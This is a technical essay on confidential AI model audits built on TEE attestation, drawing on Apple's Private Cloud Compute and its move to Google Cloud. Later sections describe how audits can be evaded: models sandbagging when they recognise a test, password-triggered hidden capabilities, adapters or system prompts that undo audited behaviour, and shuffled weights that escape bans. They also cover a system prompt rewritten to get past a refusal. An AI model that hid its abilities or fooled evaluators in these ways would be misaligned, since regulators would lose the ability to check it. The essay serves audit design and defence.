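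A small stand-in model leaves some of the code untested. A frontier model may need dozens of chips, and the software that divides the work among them does little or nothing when the model fits on one. The developer could supply a file with the same structure as its secret weights but filled with random numbers. This would exercise the same code without revealing anything the model has learned. But it would reveal the model's size and design, so the developer might allow only a few vetted inspectors to use it.

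Dittmar et al. and Zhou et al. made their discoveries on the live service, where the settings and the surrounding machines are real. An audit should therefore include a rehearsal on the actual machine, in which inspectors attack it with the stand-in loaded and the exact settings planned for the audit. After the rehearsal, the machine would restart with the same measured software and settings. The developer and the regulator would send their secrets only after that restart.

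Rewards may work less well for audit software than they do for PCC. An outsider who finds a flaw has good reason to report it for $150,000, but a developer could keep quiet and use the flaw to get a model approved, which might be worth far more than any reward. The regulator therefore can't count on hearing about every flaw people find, and should fund its own search. It should also pay for well-argued design criticisms that don't come with a working attack.

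Public inspection of this kind would support integrity, weight secrecy and test secrecy, which depend mainly on the software. It would do less for identity, which also depends on the servers that answer customers.

The public also can't examine the weights. Selmanaj could look for mistakes in darwin-init because he had a copy of it, but outsiders can't have a copy of the secret weights. Only the developer and the regulator, through its tests, can search the model for hidden faults. After the model goes on sale, outsiders can question it as Dittmar and colleagues questioned Apple's, but they will see only its answers.

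## Running the design on other companies' hardware

For its first two years, PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, so nobody could tell whether its guarantees depended on one company making the chips, writing the software and running the service. In an audit, at least one side would probably distrust such a company. In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, in its first attempt to get the same guarantees from servers it neither builds nor houses.

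Apple had a practical reason for the move. It built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini, and worked with Google and Nvidia to run the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who criticizes the design as "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". But a developer and a regulator have a similar problem when they have to share a computer that neither fully trusts.

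### How PCC works on Google's servers

Three companies supply the security hardware. Intel's processors have a feature called TDX, which runs a whole virtual machine as a TEE (a "confidential virtual machine"). Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which run the AI model, have their own confidential mode. Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server starts with unaltered software, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026).

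A cloud customer who uses TDX normally treats everything outside the confidential virtual machine as hostile and doesn't inspect it. The rest of the server can't read the encrypted memory, but timing and patterns of memory use may still reveal some information. Apple therefore also requires that outsiders can inspect all the software on the server, from the firmware up, and that none of it gives staff special access. To help outsiders inspect it, Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host, the part of the server that manages the virtual machines. PCC on Google Cloud thus combines the server hardening Apple uses in its own data centres with the memory encryption of commercial TEEs.

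Apple keeps the private keys in a second confidential virtual machine that takes no input from outside. If the key were in the same virtual machine as the code that reads incoming requests, an attacker who found a bug in that code might copy the key and decrypt other requests to that server. *OpenPcc* keeps the key next to the model in its prototype and acknowledges that a thief could use a stolen key until the machine restarts. With Apple's arrangement, the attacker could read requests as they pass through the first virtual machine but couldn't copy the key. After a short time, Apple also replaces the shared software that runs the model, so an intruder may have to break in again.

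An audit would gain less than PCC does from keeping keys in a separate virtual machine. A PCC server keeps receiving requests, so its key is more valuable than any single request. In an audit, the weights and questions are already in the memory of the machine running the test, so an intruder there doesn't need a key to read them. The separate virtual machine could protect the key that signs the score, but an intruder who controlled the test program could still get a false score signed.

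The hardware ledger would carry over better. Apple lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, mainly to guard against supply-chain attacks. Like Sakurai's certificates, the ledger could expose a key stolen from a server outside the fleet, but not one stolen from a listed server. The ledger's value also depends on who examines a server before it is listed, which Apple doesn't say in its announcement. InfoQ writes that Apple tracks the components independently of Google's own attestation, but Apple itself doesn't claim that much. If Apple copies the list from Google's inventory, the ledger mainly shows later changes.

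### When two roots of trust are better than one

For any component that could leak user data, Apple bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ takes this to mean that an attacker who compromises only one of Intel, Nvidia and Google can't break the chain of verification.

Whether two vendors are safer than one depends on what each vouches for. Suppose each vendor's root of trust has a chance $p$ of 2% of being compromised in a given year, and the two risks are independent. If both vendors must vouch for the same component, an attacker has to defeat both. If one vouches for the processor and the other for the GPU, and both chips handle unencrypted data, an attacker needs only one. The chances of a successful attack are

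$$p^2 = 0.04\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-(1-p)^2 \approx 4\%.$$

Apple's wording describes the first arrangement. *OpenPcc* is closer to the second, since Intel's hardware attests to the processor and Nvidia's to the GPU. The second arrangement is about twice as risky as relying on one vendor for everything.

The first figure also assumes that nothing can compromise both vendors at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared failure, such as a bug in code that both use. The total risk is then

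$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.0004) \approx 1.04\%.$$

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared failure. A third vendor with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

Google may be able to cause a shared failure of this kind. Google Cloud says Google designed Titan. Apple doesn't say which two roots it uses for which component, but suppose Titan and Intel both attest to a server's main processor. An outside attacker would have to defeat both roots, but Google already controls Titan. Google also has the server in its building, so it might be able to extract Intel's attestation key with a physical attack like those of 2025. Two roots would then offer little protection against a dishonest Google.

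A second root also doesn't protect against a flaw in a chip's design. If Nvidia's GPUs leaked the contents of their memory, both roots could still correctly attest that the right software was running. InfoQ's reading is therefore plausible for forged attestations but not for every failure of a single vendor.

### Promises and deliveries since June 2026

The system wasn't finished when Apple announced it. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that Apple would add the full set of protections gradually during beta testing. But Nvidia was already saying that PCC used its GPUs, so some requests may have gone to servers that lacked some of the planned protections.

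A phone might not have detected the difference, because it accepts any release that Apple has signed and logged. A regulator should therefore agree on the list of protections beforehand and send its test only after someone has confirmed that the software contains them.

Apple promised to publish all the binaries, update the Security Guide and give details of its research programme later in 2026. In early July, it published a large revision of the guide, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded. The revision set out eight design principles. ConductAtlas's list of its topics includes new features such as video analysis and speech synthesis, but nothing about Google Cloud, Intel or Nvidia, and the chapter on the hardware root of trust describes custom-built servers. InfoQ reported the same month that the update on Google Cloud and the details of the research programme were still to come. ConductAtlas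 last captured the guide's front page on 21 October and had recorded no change since 14 August.

Apple doesn't appear to have announced that all the protections are in place, though it may have added them without saying so. It had promised to publish the guide by the end of the year, but people who sent requests over the summer relied on a design that outsiders knew mostly from a short announcement.

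The outside examination of Apple's servers didn't yet cover Google Cloud either. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than five weeks before the announcement. If Apple keeps to its quarterly schedule, the next report could include the first weeks on Google Cloud, but only if Apple and its auditor extend the scope to servers that Google prepares.

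Apple has also promised researchers access to live PCC nodes in a research mode. This could reveal flaws in the Blackwell GPUs that the Virtual Research Environment can't. Anyone with a suitable Mac can study the older software at home without telling Apple what they are looking for. But researchers get access to a live node through Apple's reward programme, so Apple can decide who gets it and may be able to watch what they do. The research mode may also differ from the mode that serves customers, which researchers could check by comparing the two modes' measurements.

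In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer who builds on PCC asked how users could find out where PCC had processed a given request. The user's device presumably has this information, because it has to validate attestations from Intel's hardware and Apple's chips differently. A regulator would need the same information from customers' devices if an AI developer served its model from several kinds of server.

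### Google's audit and Anthropic's outline

Google's rival to PCC, Private AI Compute, answers requests with its Gemini models. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and AMD-based TEEs that isolate data from the host. Its attestation therefore relies partly on an outside vendor, as *OpenPcc*'s does.

Apple publishes PCC's binaries for anyone to study, and its paid auditor examines only how Apple prepares and protects the servers. Google hired a security company, NCC Group (2025), which reviewed source code for the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, the transparency log and the rules on administrators' access. PCC's researchers often lack this kind of material. But *OpenPcc* reports that Google publishes neither binaries nor source code, so nobody else can repeat the review.

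| | Attestation | Published binaries | Log | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Apple's hardware keys | Yes, within 90 days | Apple keeps it | Server preparation, every quarter |
| PCC on Google Cloud | At least two vendors for sensitive components | Promised | Apple keeps the software log and the hardware ledger | Latest report predates the launch |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD-based, plus Google's own hardware | None, according to *OpenPcc* | Part of Google's system; NCC Group reviewed it | NCC Group, selected components |
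| *OpenPcc*'s design | Intel and Nvidia, through a service run by Intel | The operator publishes them | The operator publishes the measurements | The paper's own analysis |

A developer under audit would probably prefer Google's approach, because one company sees the code under a confidentiality agreement and competitors don't see it. But the auditor's report covers only the version the auditor saw, and outsiders can't study later versions without the binaries. Google calls its audit a "foundational step" and says it plans more transparency and attestation. A one-time review is less of a problem for a single test of a secret model, because the machine can be set to accept only the exact version the auditor read.

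Anthropic has more in common with the developer in an audit, because it trains frontier models and has valuable weights to protect. *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's published design as an outline without a working implementation, and says Anthropic has released neither binaries nor code for it. In the design, inference data (the user's prompt and the model's answer) stays inside a TEE, and a loader program outside communicates with the TEE over a secure channel. The text of *OpenPcc* says that Apple, Google and Anthropic all provide remote attestation, but its table gives Anthropic no credit for it.

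The table can't show whether the design would protect weights. *OpenPcc* grades each system on seven properties:

1. End-to-end encryption: only the server that runs the model can read the request.
2. Data non-retention: nothing from the request remains afterwards.
3. Reproducible builds: outsiders can rebuild the software and get the same measurement.
4. User anonymity: the request doesn't reveal who sent it.
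5. Remote attestation: the user can check the server before sending anything.
6. Separation of trust: the company that runs the service doesn't vouch for its own hardware.
7. Non-proprietary hardware: anyone can buy the machines.

None of these concerns the weights. In its announcement of PCC on Google Cloud, Apple likewise promises to protect user data and doesn't mention the models it places on Google's servers. To protect weights, the developer would have to check the machine's attestation before sending them, as in Trask and colleagues' procedure. This uses the same hardware as protecting a prompt, so a private AI service could add it fairly easily. But someone would have to inspect the software again for ways to steal the weights, because a program that deletes prompts may still let the machine's operator copy the model.

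Apple's grades in the table are also out of date for the part of PCC that runs on Google Cloud. *OpenPcc* graded the 2024 design and gave it no credit for separation of trust or non-proprietary hardware. On Google Cloud, companies other than Apple vouch for the chips, and other customers can rent machines with Intel's and Nvidia's protections. Apple still approves all the software and keeps the log and the ledger, so it has given up less control than the change of hardware suggests.

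### What encryption costs on one GPU

*OpenPcc*'s measurements are more useful than its grades. The prototype ran Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The processor ran a confidential virtual machine and exchanged encrypted data with the GPU. The comparison system had the same hardware and intermediate server but none of the protections. The researchers tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of prompts handled at once.

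In the median case, the protections increased the time before the first word appeared by 6.73% and slowed the rest of the answer by 3.78%. The added delay was proportionally largest for short jobs. With four prompts of 32 tokens each, the wait for the first word rose from 31.1 to 35.6 milliseconds. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, it rose from 2,700 to 2,722 milliseconds, a smaller proportion because the GPU's work grew much more than the delay from the protections.

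Collecting and checking an attestation took about two seconds. If $N$ requests share it, the cost per request in milliseconds is

$$\frac{2032}{N} + 1.53,$$

where 1.53 milliseconds is the time for the user's own checks. This comes to about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests and less than 4 for 1,000. An audit could insist on a fresh attestation before each of 300 questions and lose about ten minutes.

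The prototype produced 88 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time. At that speed, a regulator's test of 300 questions with answers averaging 500 tokens, or 150,000 tokens in total, would take 28 minutes. The prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, which ran a model of the same size in a TEE without a GPU, would need almost 23 hours. *OpenPcc* also cites THOR, a system that computes directly on encrypted data, which removes the need to trust a chip. THOR produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so the same test would take almost nine days. A regulator could wait nine days, but a larger model would take longer.

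The conditions of *OpenPcc*'s experiment were favourable. The user's program, the intermediate server and the model were all on one physical machine, so requests didn't travel over a real network. Prompts had at most 1,024 tokens and answers 128, whereas a test of dangerous abilities may require a model to read long documents or work for hours. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable for an audit, but the order of magnitude is probably right for a small model. Making a test take 5% or even 30% longer would not prevent an audit.

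### A model that needs thirteen GPUs

A frontier model may not fit on one GPU. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. With 80 gigabytes per GPU, the smallest possible number is

$$\left\lceil \frac{1000}{80} \right\rceil = 13.$$

The GPUs also need memory for the questions and intermediate results, so the real number is higher. Chips with 160 gigabytes each would reduce the minimum to seven.

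Every one of these GPUs needs an attestation, because a single tampered GPU could leak its share of the weights, which is about 77 gigabytes if they are spread evenly over 13 GPUs. It could also alter the model's answers by changing the numbers it passes on. It might reveal users' questions too. While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in the KV cache, and *OpenPcc* cites research showing that an attacker can reconstruct prompts from that cache. Depending on how the software divides the work, one GPU may hold enough of the cache for an attacker to recover a large part of a question.

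The developer could also give the regulator 13 valid attestations and then connect a different GPU in place of one of those attested. To prevent this, the machine in charge has to check each GPU's attestation, agree on an encryption key with that GPU, and send data only over the connection encrypted with that key. In *OpenPcc*'s prototype, the processor does this with its one GPU. A larger machine needs the same protection on the links between GPUs, and on the network if the model runs on more than one server. The signed record of the audit should list every chip's identifier, so that both sides can compare the list with the chips they inspected.

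These links may also make the slowdown, which was small on one GPU, larger on many. When several GPUs share each layer of a model, they have to exchange results before they can continue. Suppose a model has 120 layers with two exchanges in each, and encryption delays every exchange by 10 microseconds. This adds 2.4 milliseconds per token, so a system that took 11.4 milliseconds per token would take 13.8, or 21% longer. These numbers are invented, and the actual delay depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. *OpenPcc* couldn't measure this delay because it used only one GPU.

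PCC on Google Cloud doesn't settle the question either. Apple describes it as the first complete confidential system for running AI models that can operate "at global scale", but a service can reach that scale by running many separate copies of a model, each on a few chips. Apple doesn't say in its announcement how many GPUs one copy of its largest model needs.

Compressing the same model to half a byte per parameter would shrink it to 500 gigabytes, which would fit on seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. But the compressed file would have a different hash, and the model may answer some questions differently. The developer should compress the model for the audit only if it also deploys the compressed version. Otherwise, the regulator would be testing weights that customers don't use.

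A slower test is still affordable. If encryption across many GPUs doubled the time, a day of testing would become two.

### Vendors that neither side controls

Using outside vendors' hardware partly answers the objection that Apple vouches for itself. If Intel and Nvidia both have to confirm what an audit machine is running, a developer can't forge an attestation just by certifying its own key. It would need the vendors' help or have to break into their hardware. A regulator that wanted to steal the weights would face the same obstacle.

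The vendors still have a stake in the outcome. A chip maker may sell a large developer many thousands of chips, and a developer that fails an audit may buy fewer. Google's position is more difficult because it designs Titan, runs the data centre and trains models that compete with other developers' models. Titan would be a reasonable second root for an audit of a company with no ties to Google, but not for an audit of Gemini.

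InfoQ reports that DigiCert, which issues website certificates, now provides independent attestation for Google's confidential machines. An audit could have such a company check the evidence, so that Intel wouldn't have to judge Nvidia's hardware as well as its own. But DigiCert couldn't detect a report signed with a stolen key.

The chips may also have flaws that no vendor knows about. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*, which describes joint security work with AMD, acknowledges that closed firmware and proprietary hardware make TEEs hard to review. Apple's promise to publish all the binaries could help if it includes the firmware from Intel and Nvidia, though the binaries wouldn't reveal a flaw in the silicon. Using two vendors lowers the risk from a flaw in one company's design, but all 13 GPUs in the example would have the same design, so they would share any flaw in it.

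Government demands are another risk. Apple, Google, Intel, Nvidia and AMD are all American companies, and Sandhu asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought in court. Google can't simply replace the software, because Apple's devices accept only releases that Apple has approved, but it could give officials access to the building and the servers. A government that could also compel Intel or Nvidia to help might not need a physical attack. Two roots of trust would give no protection if the government could order both vendors to cooperate.

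How much the vendors' nationality matters depends on who is auditing whom. When an American regulator tests an American developer, using American vendors adds little to the powers the government already has. A European regulator testing the same developer might worry that American officials could obtain its test questions. A Chinese developer would have good reason not to send its weights to a machine whose roots of trust were all American, and an American developer would have the same reason to avoid a machine with only Chinese chips. Two suitable vendors from rival countries could reassure both sides, but only if both vouched for the same components. If each vouched for a different part of the machine, either government could break the protection alone. Where no such pair exists, the two sides have to rely more on guarding the machine together and certifying its keys themselves.

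Apple also had advantages that few auditors would have. It writes all the PCC software, and it is such a large customer that Google helped build open-source host software to meet its requirements. Google Cloud has since presented this work as part of its confidential computing services, so a regulator may be able to rent something similar. The regulator would still have to get the developer to accept the software, and might need a law to make the developer take part.

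## What a proof about weights can and cannot say about a model

Even if every PCC server ran exactly the published code, the model could still write a summary that left out the one sentence that mattered. An audit tests the model itself, so a regulator needs to know how far evidence about a file of weights supports a claim about the behaviour customers will see.

### How PCC treats Apple's own models

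Apple gives the model files on a PCC node the same integrity protection as the code. The technique comes from the Signed System Volume, the read-only part of a Mac's disk that holds the operating system. macOS keeps hashes of the volume's contents in a tree, much like the one in the transparency log, and checks data against the tree when reading it. If an intruder or a failing disk altered a single weight, the hashes would no longer match and the node should reject the file.

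This protects the models against everyone except Apple, which approves the files. Outsiders would need a public record of the weights to notice if Apple replaced a model. Apple's promise to log and publish PCC's software covers code, and weights are data. Apple did not promise to log or publish the weights in its June 2024 announcement or in the one releasing its research tools. It gives researchers demonstration models instead. ConductAtlas's record of the Security Guide's 2026 table of contents shows entries on the software layers, the attestation bundle and the assets that nodes receive from the cloud, but none on publishing production weights.

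A node may still attest the hashes of its weights. If Apple packaged a model like an application, for example, the package's hash could appear in the log. Outsiders would then know the day the model changed, but nothing else about it. Either way, PCC lets outsiders inspect the software around the model but not the model itself, presumably because anyone could copy published weights.

Without a hash, outsiders have to infer from the answers whether the model has changed, as Dittmar and colleagues did when they repeated some of their questions. They found no change, despite the announcement of a new model in January 2026. Suppose a replacement model would answer a share $d$ of all questions differently. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions all get the old answer is

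$$(1-d)^n.$$

If $d$ is 1%, this is 37% for 100 questions and 5% for 300. But a developer could change only how the model answers questions about weapons, and no number of general-knowledge questions would reveal that. Comparing two hashes would reveal this or any other change.

### Four premises between a hash and a safe model

Suppose a regulator has what PCC's users may lack, a signed hash of the weights. The argument that the model on sale is as safe as the audit found it has four premises:

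1. The servers that answer customers loaded weights with the hash 7d1c.
2. The auditor tested weights with the hash 7d1c.
3. The test measured what matters.
4. Customers use the weights in the same way as the test did.

Attestation is very good evidence about the hashes but much weaker evidence about the quality of the test and how customers use the model. Suppose the regulator is 95% sure of the hash on the customers' servers, 95% sure of the hash on the audit machine, 70% sure that the test was a good one and 70% sure that customers use the model the way it was tested. These numbers are invented, but a regulator that spends its whole budget on cryptography could easily end up in this position. If the four are independent, the regulator can be about 44% sure that the whole argument holds. Perfect attestation on both machines would raise this to only 49%, while raising confidence in the test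 and the use to 85% each would bring it to 65%.

### Whether customers' servers loaded 7d1c

Trask and colleagues' procedure stops at the audit machine. Schnabl and colleagues extend theirs to the servers that answer customers:

1. A TEE on such a server fetches the signed record of the audit from a transparency log and includes it in its own attestation.
2. The developer sends the TEE the encrypted weights.
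3. The TEE hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the audited one.
4. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted question.
5. The TEE returns the answer with a new attestation.

The attestation in the last step contains

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{a}(h_W \,\|\, p \,\|\, x \,\|\, R),$$

where $h_W$ is the hash of the weights, $p$ the question, $x$ the answer and $R$ the audit result. The user can keep it. If a model with an excellent audit score explains how to make a nerve agent, the user can prove to the regulator that the audited model gave that answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident, to show which model was driving. The check would also catch a developer who deployed the wrong version by mistake.

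Attestation protects only customers whose software requires it. Apple can make every iPhone reject unattested servers, but an AI developer also sells access to businesses that write their own software, and could send some of them to servers without a trusted execution environment (TEE). The regulator would have to require attestation for every server that runs the model, and occasionally buy access under another name to check whether the server provides it.

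The hash also has to cover everything used in the calculation. Since 2021, Trail of Bits has published attacks that alter machine-learning software as it runs. One of them put malicious operators into ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running models. An operator is a single step of the calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If an attacker replaces an operator, the model's answers change even though the hash of the weights stays the same.

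It seems easy to leave something out of a measurement. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a hostile commentary on PCC's move to Google Cloud, reports that Trail of Bits examined a similar system at WhatsApp and found eight serious ways to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. This account is second-hand, and Apple's system may not have the same flaws. But an incomplete measurement produces no error message, so someone has to look for what is missing.

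### When the weights change

Developers usually modify a trained model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or compressing it to save memory. Either one changes the hash, but, as with software, you can't tell from the new hash how much the behaviour has changed.

Two files can also have different hashes and behave identically. Part of a typical model takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes

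$$y = V\,\phi(Ux),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are tables of weights and $\phi$ acts on each intermediate number separately. If the developer shuffles the rows of $U$ and shuffles the columns of $V$ to match, $y$ stays the same apart from tiny rounding differences. With only four intermediate numbers there are already 24 possible orders, and real models have thousands.

A regulator can therefore keep a list of approved hashes, but a list of banned ones would be useless, because a developer whose model failed could shuffle its weights in seconds and submit it as a new model. The audit log would show another run, but not that it was a second attempt with the same model. The regulator might notice that the two models gave the same answers if it kept the answers or had the audit machine compare them.

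For compressed models, Schnabl and colleagues propose a preparatory step inside a TEE. The developer loads the original weights, and the TEE compresses them and signs the hashes of both versions as a pair. Anyone can then check, for example, that file e580 is a compressed copy of file 7d1c. The researchers suggest that a developer could deploy the original and have the auditor test the smaller copy as "a valid approximation".

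Their own results are a reason for caution. They compressed the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from 16 bits per weight to 4, which cut the number of possible values for each weight from 65,536 to 16. On 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the original 58.9%. The two also differed in how much text they could take in at once, so compression may explain only part of the gap. On prompts meant to provoke toxic replies, the two models scored almost the same, with 2.4% of the compressed model's answers toxic and 2.6% of the original's.

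In a test of dangerous abilities, an error like the one on MMLU would favour the developer, because the auditor would be testing a less capable model than customers get. The signed pair of hashes proves where the smaller file came from, but the regulator still has to test the version customers get or measure how far the two versions differ on the ability being tested.

Schnabl and colleagues mention that the same step could cover fine-tuning. The TEE could sign the hashes of the old weights, the training examples and the new weights. The regulator would then know, for instance, that the developer had fine-tuned the model on only 5,000 agreed customer-service conversations. It wouldn't know whether this training had weakened the model's refusals, since even harmless-looking training can have side effects. A reasonable rule would be to give every new version a short test, and to repeat the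 full audit if the result changes by more than chance would explain.

### The same weights with a different result

A request to PCC includes much more than the user's text. Dittmar and colleagues found that it also names a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, along with the language and the feature that the person is using. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for one task. In a common design, it changes a table of weights $W$ to

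$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. The file with $W$ in it never changes, so it keeps its hash. A developer could have the plain model audited and serve customers with an adapter that makes it more obliging.

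A few sentences of text can also change a model's behavior. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Dittmar and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, without changing the weights, to make Apple's model choose between the identical job applications. The model had otherwise declined to choose.

| Part of the deployment | What it does | How it could undo an audit |
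|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | It tells the model to answer every question in full |
| Adapter | Adjusts the weights for one task | It weakens refusals |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the pieces that the model processes | An unfamiliar split gets a forbidden word past the model's training |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters into the choice of each word | Rare harmful answers become more common |
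| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | The model looks up what it didn't know in the test |
| Safety filter | Blocks some requests and answers | The developer switches it off for a large customer |

It would be impractical for the regulator to forbid any change to these, because a chatbot's system prompt may contain today's date, and business customers usually write their own. It is more practical to test the model under the worst conditions the regulator can devise: no filter, good tools, and a system prompt that urges the model to help. If it still can't help an amateur make a weapon, stricter conditions shouldn't make it more dangerous. The result would go out of date when somebody invented a better tool. A model that is dangerous without its filter but safe with it would fail this test, so it needs a second test of the filter, plus proof that the filter is running.

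### What a signed score measures

An attested score looks precise, and it may be precise about very little. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three machines and got 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU. They put the differences down to chance in the choice of words. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2\%,$$

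so a signed score of 51.4% is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 47% to 56%.

The marking rules matter even more here. The model scored 51.4% when answers the marking program couldn't read were counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were left out, which implies that about 52 of the 500 answers were unreadable. In a test of dangerous abilities, counting unreadable answers as wrong lets a developer lower the score by training the model to give answers the program can't read. Attestation does help with this problem, because it locks in the marking program before either side knows the result.

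Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. Dittmar and colleagues tried a standard personality questionnaire and found that it worked badly, because AI models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. A model might agree that it prefers to work in a team and, a few questions later, that it prefers to work alone. A TEE would sign the results of such a test just as it would sign those of a valid one.

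A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by models among the threats to current audits, citing a 2025 report by van der Weij and colleagues that language models can do this strategically. The hash can't rule this out, because it shows only that the same function answers the regulator and the customers, and that function can treat their questions differently.

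A small change to a prompt can change a model's answer. In July 2025, Dittmar and colleagues asked Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek about a runaway trolley that would kill five lobsters unless someone diverted it towards a cat. All four chose to divert it. When the researchers added that the cat's name was Henry, all four chose not to divert it. A model whose answer depends on a cat's name could just as well answer differently because of a multiple-choice format, an invented company or a missing internet connection, any of which can indicate a test. The experiment did not show that the models recognised a test.

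A developer could also deliberately train the difference into a model. Suppose a model reveals what it knows about weapons only after a password of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion possibilities, so an auditor who tried a million a day would need some 570 years to try them all. The developer could sell the password even if the auditor conducted the audit honestly and the hashes matched on every server.

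If the servers that answer customers are TEEs of the kind Schnabl and colleagues describe, the regulator can make its test harder to recognise by sending its questions through the ordinary service, a few at a time, in the style of real users. The developer can't see the questions, and each answer comes back with the hash of the weights, so the regulator knows which model gave it. This works against a model that looks for signs of an exam, but not against one that hides behaviour until it is given a password.

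### Reading code and reading weights

A reviewer who found a password check in ordinary software would recognize it immediately, because one step of the code would compare the user's text with a stored string and do something different if they matched. Even in machine code without names, the comparison is in a particular place, and a patient reader can trace what depends on it.

A model's weights have no particular place to look for a given behavior, because training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the answers improve, and nothing forces it to keep each ability in one part of the file. A single weight may slightly influence French grammar, chemistry and politeness. Researchers have had some success in tracing particular concepts through a model, but nobody can read a frontier model from beginning to end and certify that it contains no password. So although publishing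 PCC's binaries helps outsiders a great deal, publishing a model's weights would help them less than one might expect.

An auditor can still learn a good deal from inside the model that questions and answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Schnabl and colleagues cite, argue that questions and answers alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. While a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An auditor can collect the activations $v$ for some questions that look like an exam and some that look like ordinary use, and train a small classifier, or probe, to tell them apart:

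$$P(\text{test}) = \sigma(u \cdot v + b),$$

where $u$ and $b$ are what the probe learns and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe says "test" for most of the regulator's questions and few real ones, the score is suspect. The auditor can then subtract some multiple of $u$ from the activations, which may remove whatever marks the question as a test, and see whether the answers become more dangerous.

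These results can mislead, because the probe may have learned to detect the letters A to D rather than anything the model uses, and altering activations can make a model worse at everything. A cruder check is to fine-tune the model briefly on similar questions. If its score jumps after a few dozen examples, the model probably already had the ability and wasn't showing it. An auditor with access to the weights can also calculate which changes to a question would alter the answer most. This is a far better way to search for a hidden trigger than guessing, though it may still fail.

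A TEE suits this work because a program can study the activations without any person seeing them. But the two sides have to limit what the program outputs. If a layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for a million tokens fill about 8 gigabytes, half the size of the uncompressed Llama model. An auditor who could keep that data might learn a lot about the weights. A single percentage from the probe would be safe. Ordinary answers raise the same concern. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that people can extract information about a model by questioning it, and they leave the problem unsolved.

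### Model audits inside TEEs so far

In 2023, OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, described an evaluation that used TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues consider that evaluation too specialised and too hard to reproduce. Their own prototype used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, and ran three automated benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which contains prompts that may provoke toxic replies. They compared four machines to measure the overhead of the TEE itself.

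| Machine | Tokens a second | Price of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four processor cores in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Eight cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the same four cores by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to leave some cores for the host. At the paper's prices, the prototype costs about 48 times as much in the enclave as a graphics processor does. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is too low because it is for ordinary cores without an enclave.

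Neither number is alarming for an audit, since a test that produces 150,000 tokens would cost $8.70 in the enclave. The main obstacle was the model's size. An enclave has no permanent storage, and a large file built into its starting image can take up several times its own size in memory, so the researchers had to send the weights in after startup and compress them to fit. They expected a version on graphics processors to cost as little as five times the normal price. *OpenPcc* has since measured a slowdown of only a few percent on one such processor, so their estimate was probably too high for small models.

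The prototype has other limits. A program can mark all three benchmarks. If human experts had to judge long answers about laboratory work, those answers would have to leave the machine, and both sides would need to agree on who could read them. Schnabl and colleagues assumed that encrypted memory would stop an attacker with physical access, but the attacks of 2025 defeated it on Intel's and AMD's processors. They suggest running the audit separately on several makers' TEEs. An attacker would then have to break all of them to forge a result, but the weights and questions could be stolen from more places.

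No real secrets were at stake, because Llama's weights and the benchmarks are public. The later Gemini pilot had a secret model and unseen questions, so in that respect it is better evidence that two organisations can work this way. Schnabl and colleagues measured the audit step, but the identity claim depends on their proposal for customers' servers, which remains a design without performance figures.

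### Proofs that don't need a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would get rid of the guarded room and the chip maker. The developer publishes $C = H(r \,\|\, W)$, a disguised hash of its weights $W$ with a random string $r$. After running the test $T$, it proves the statement

$$\text{"I know } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } C = H(r \,\|\, W) \text{ and } W \text{ scores } s \text{ on } T\text{"}$$

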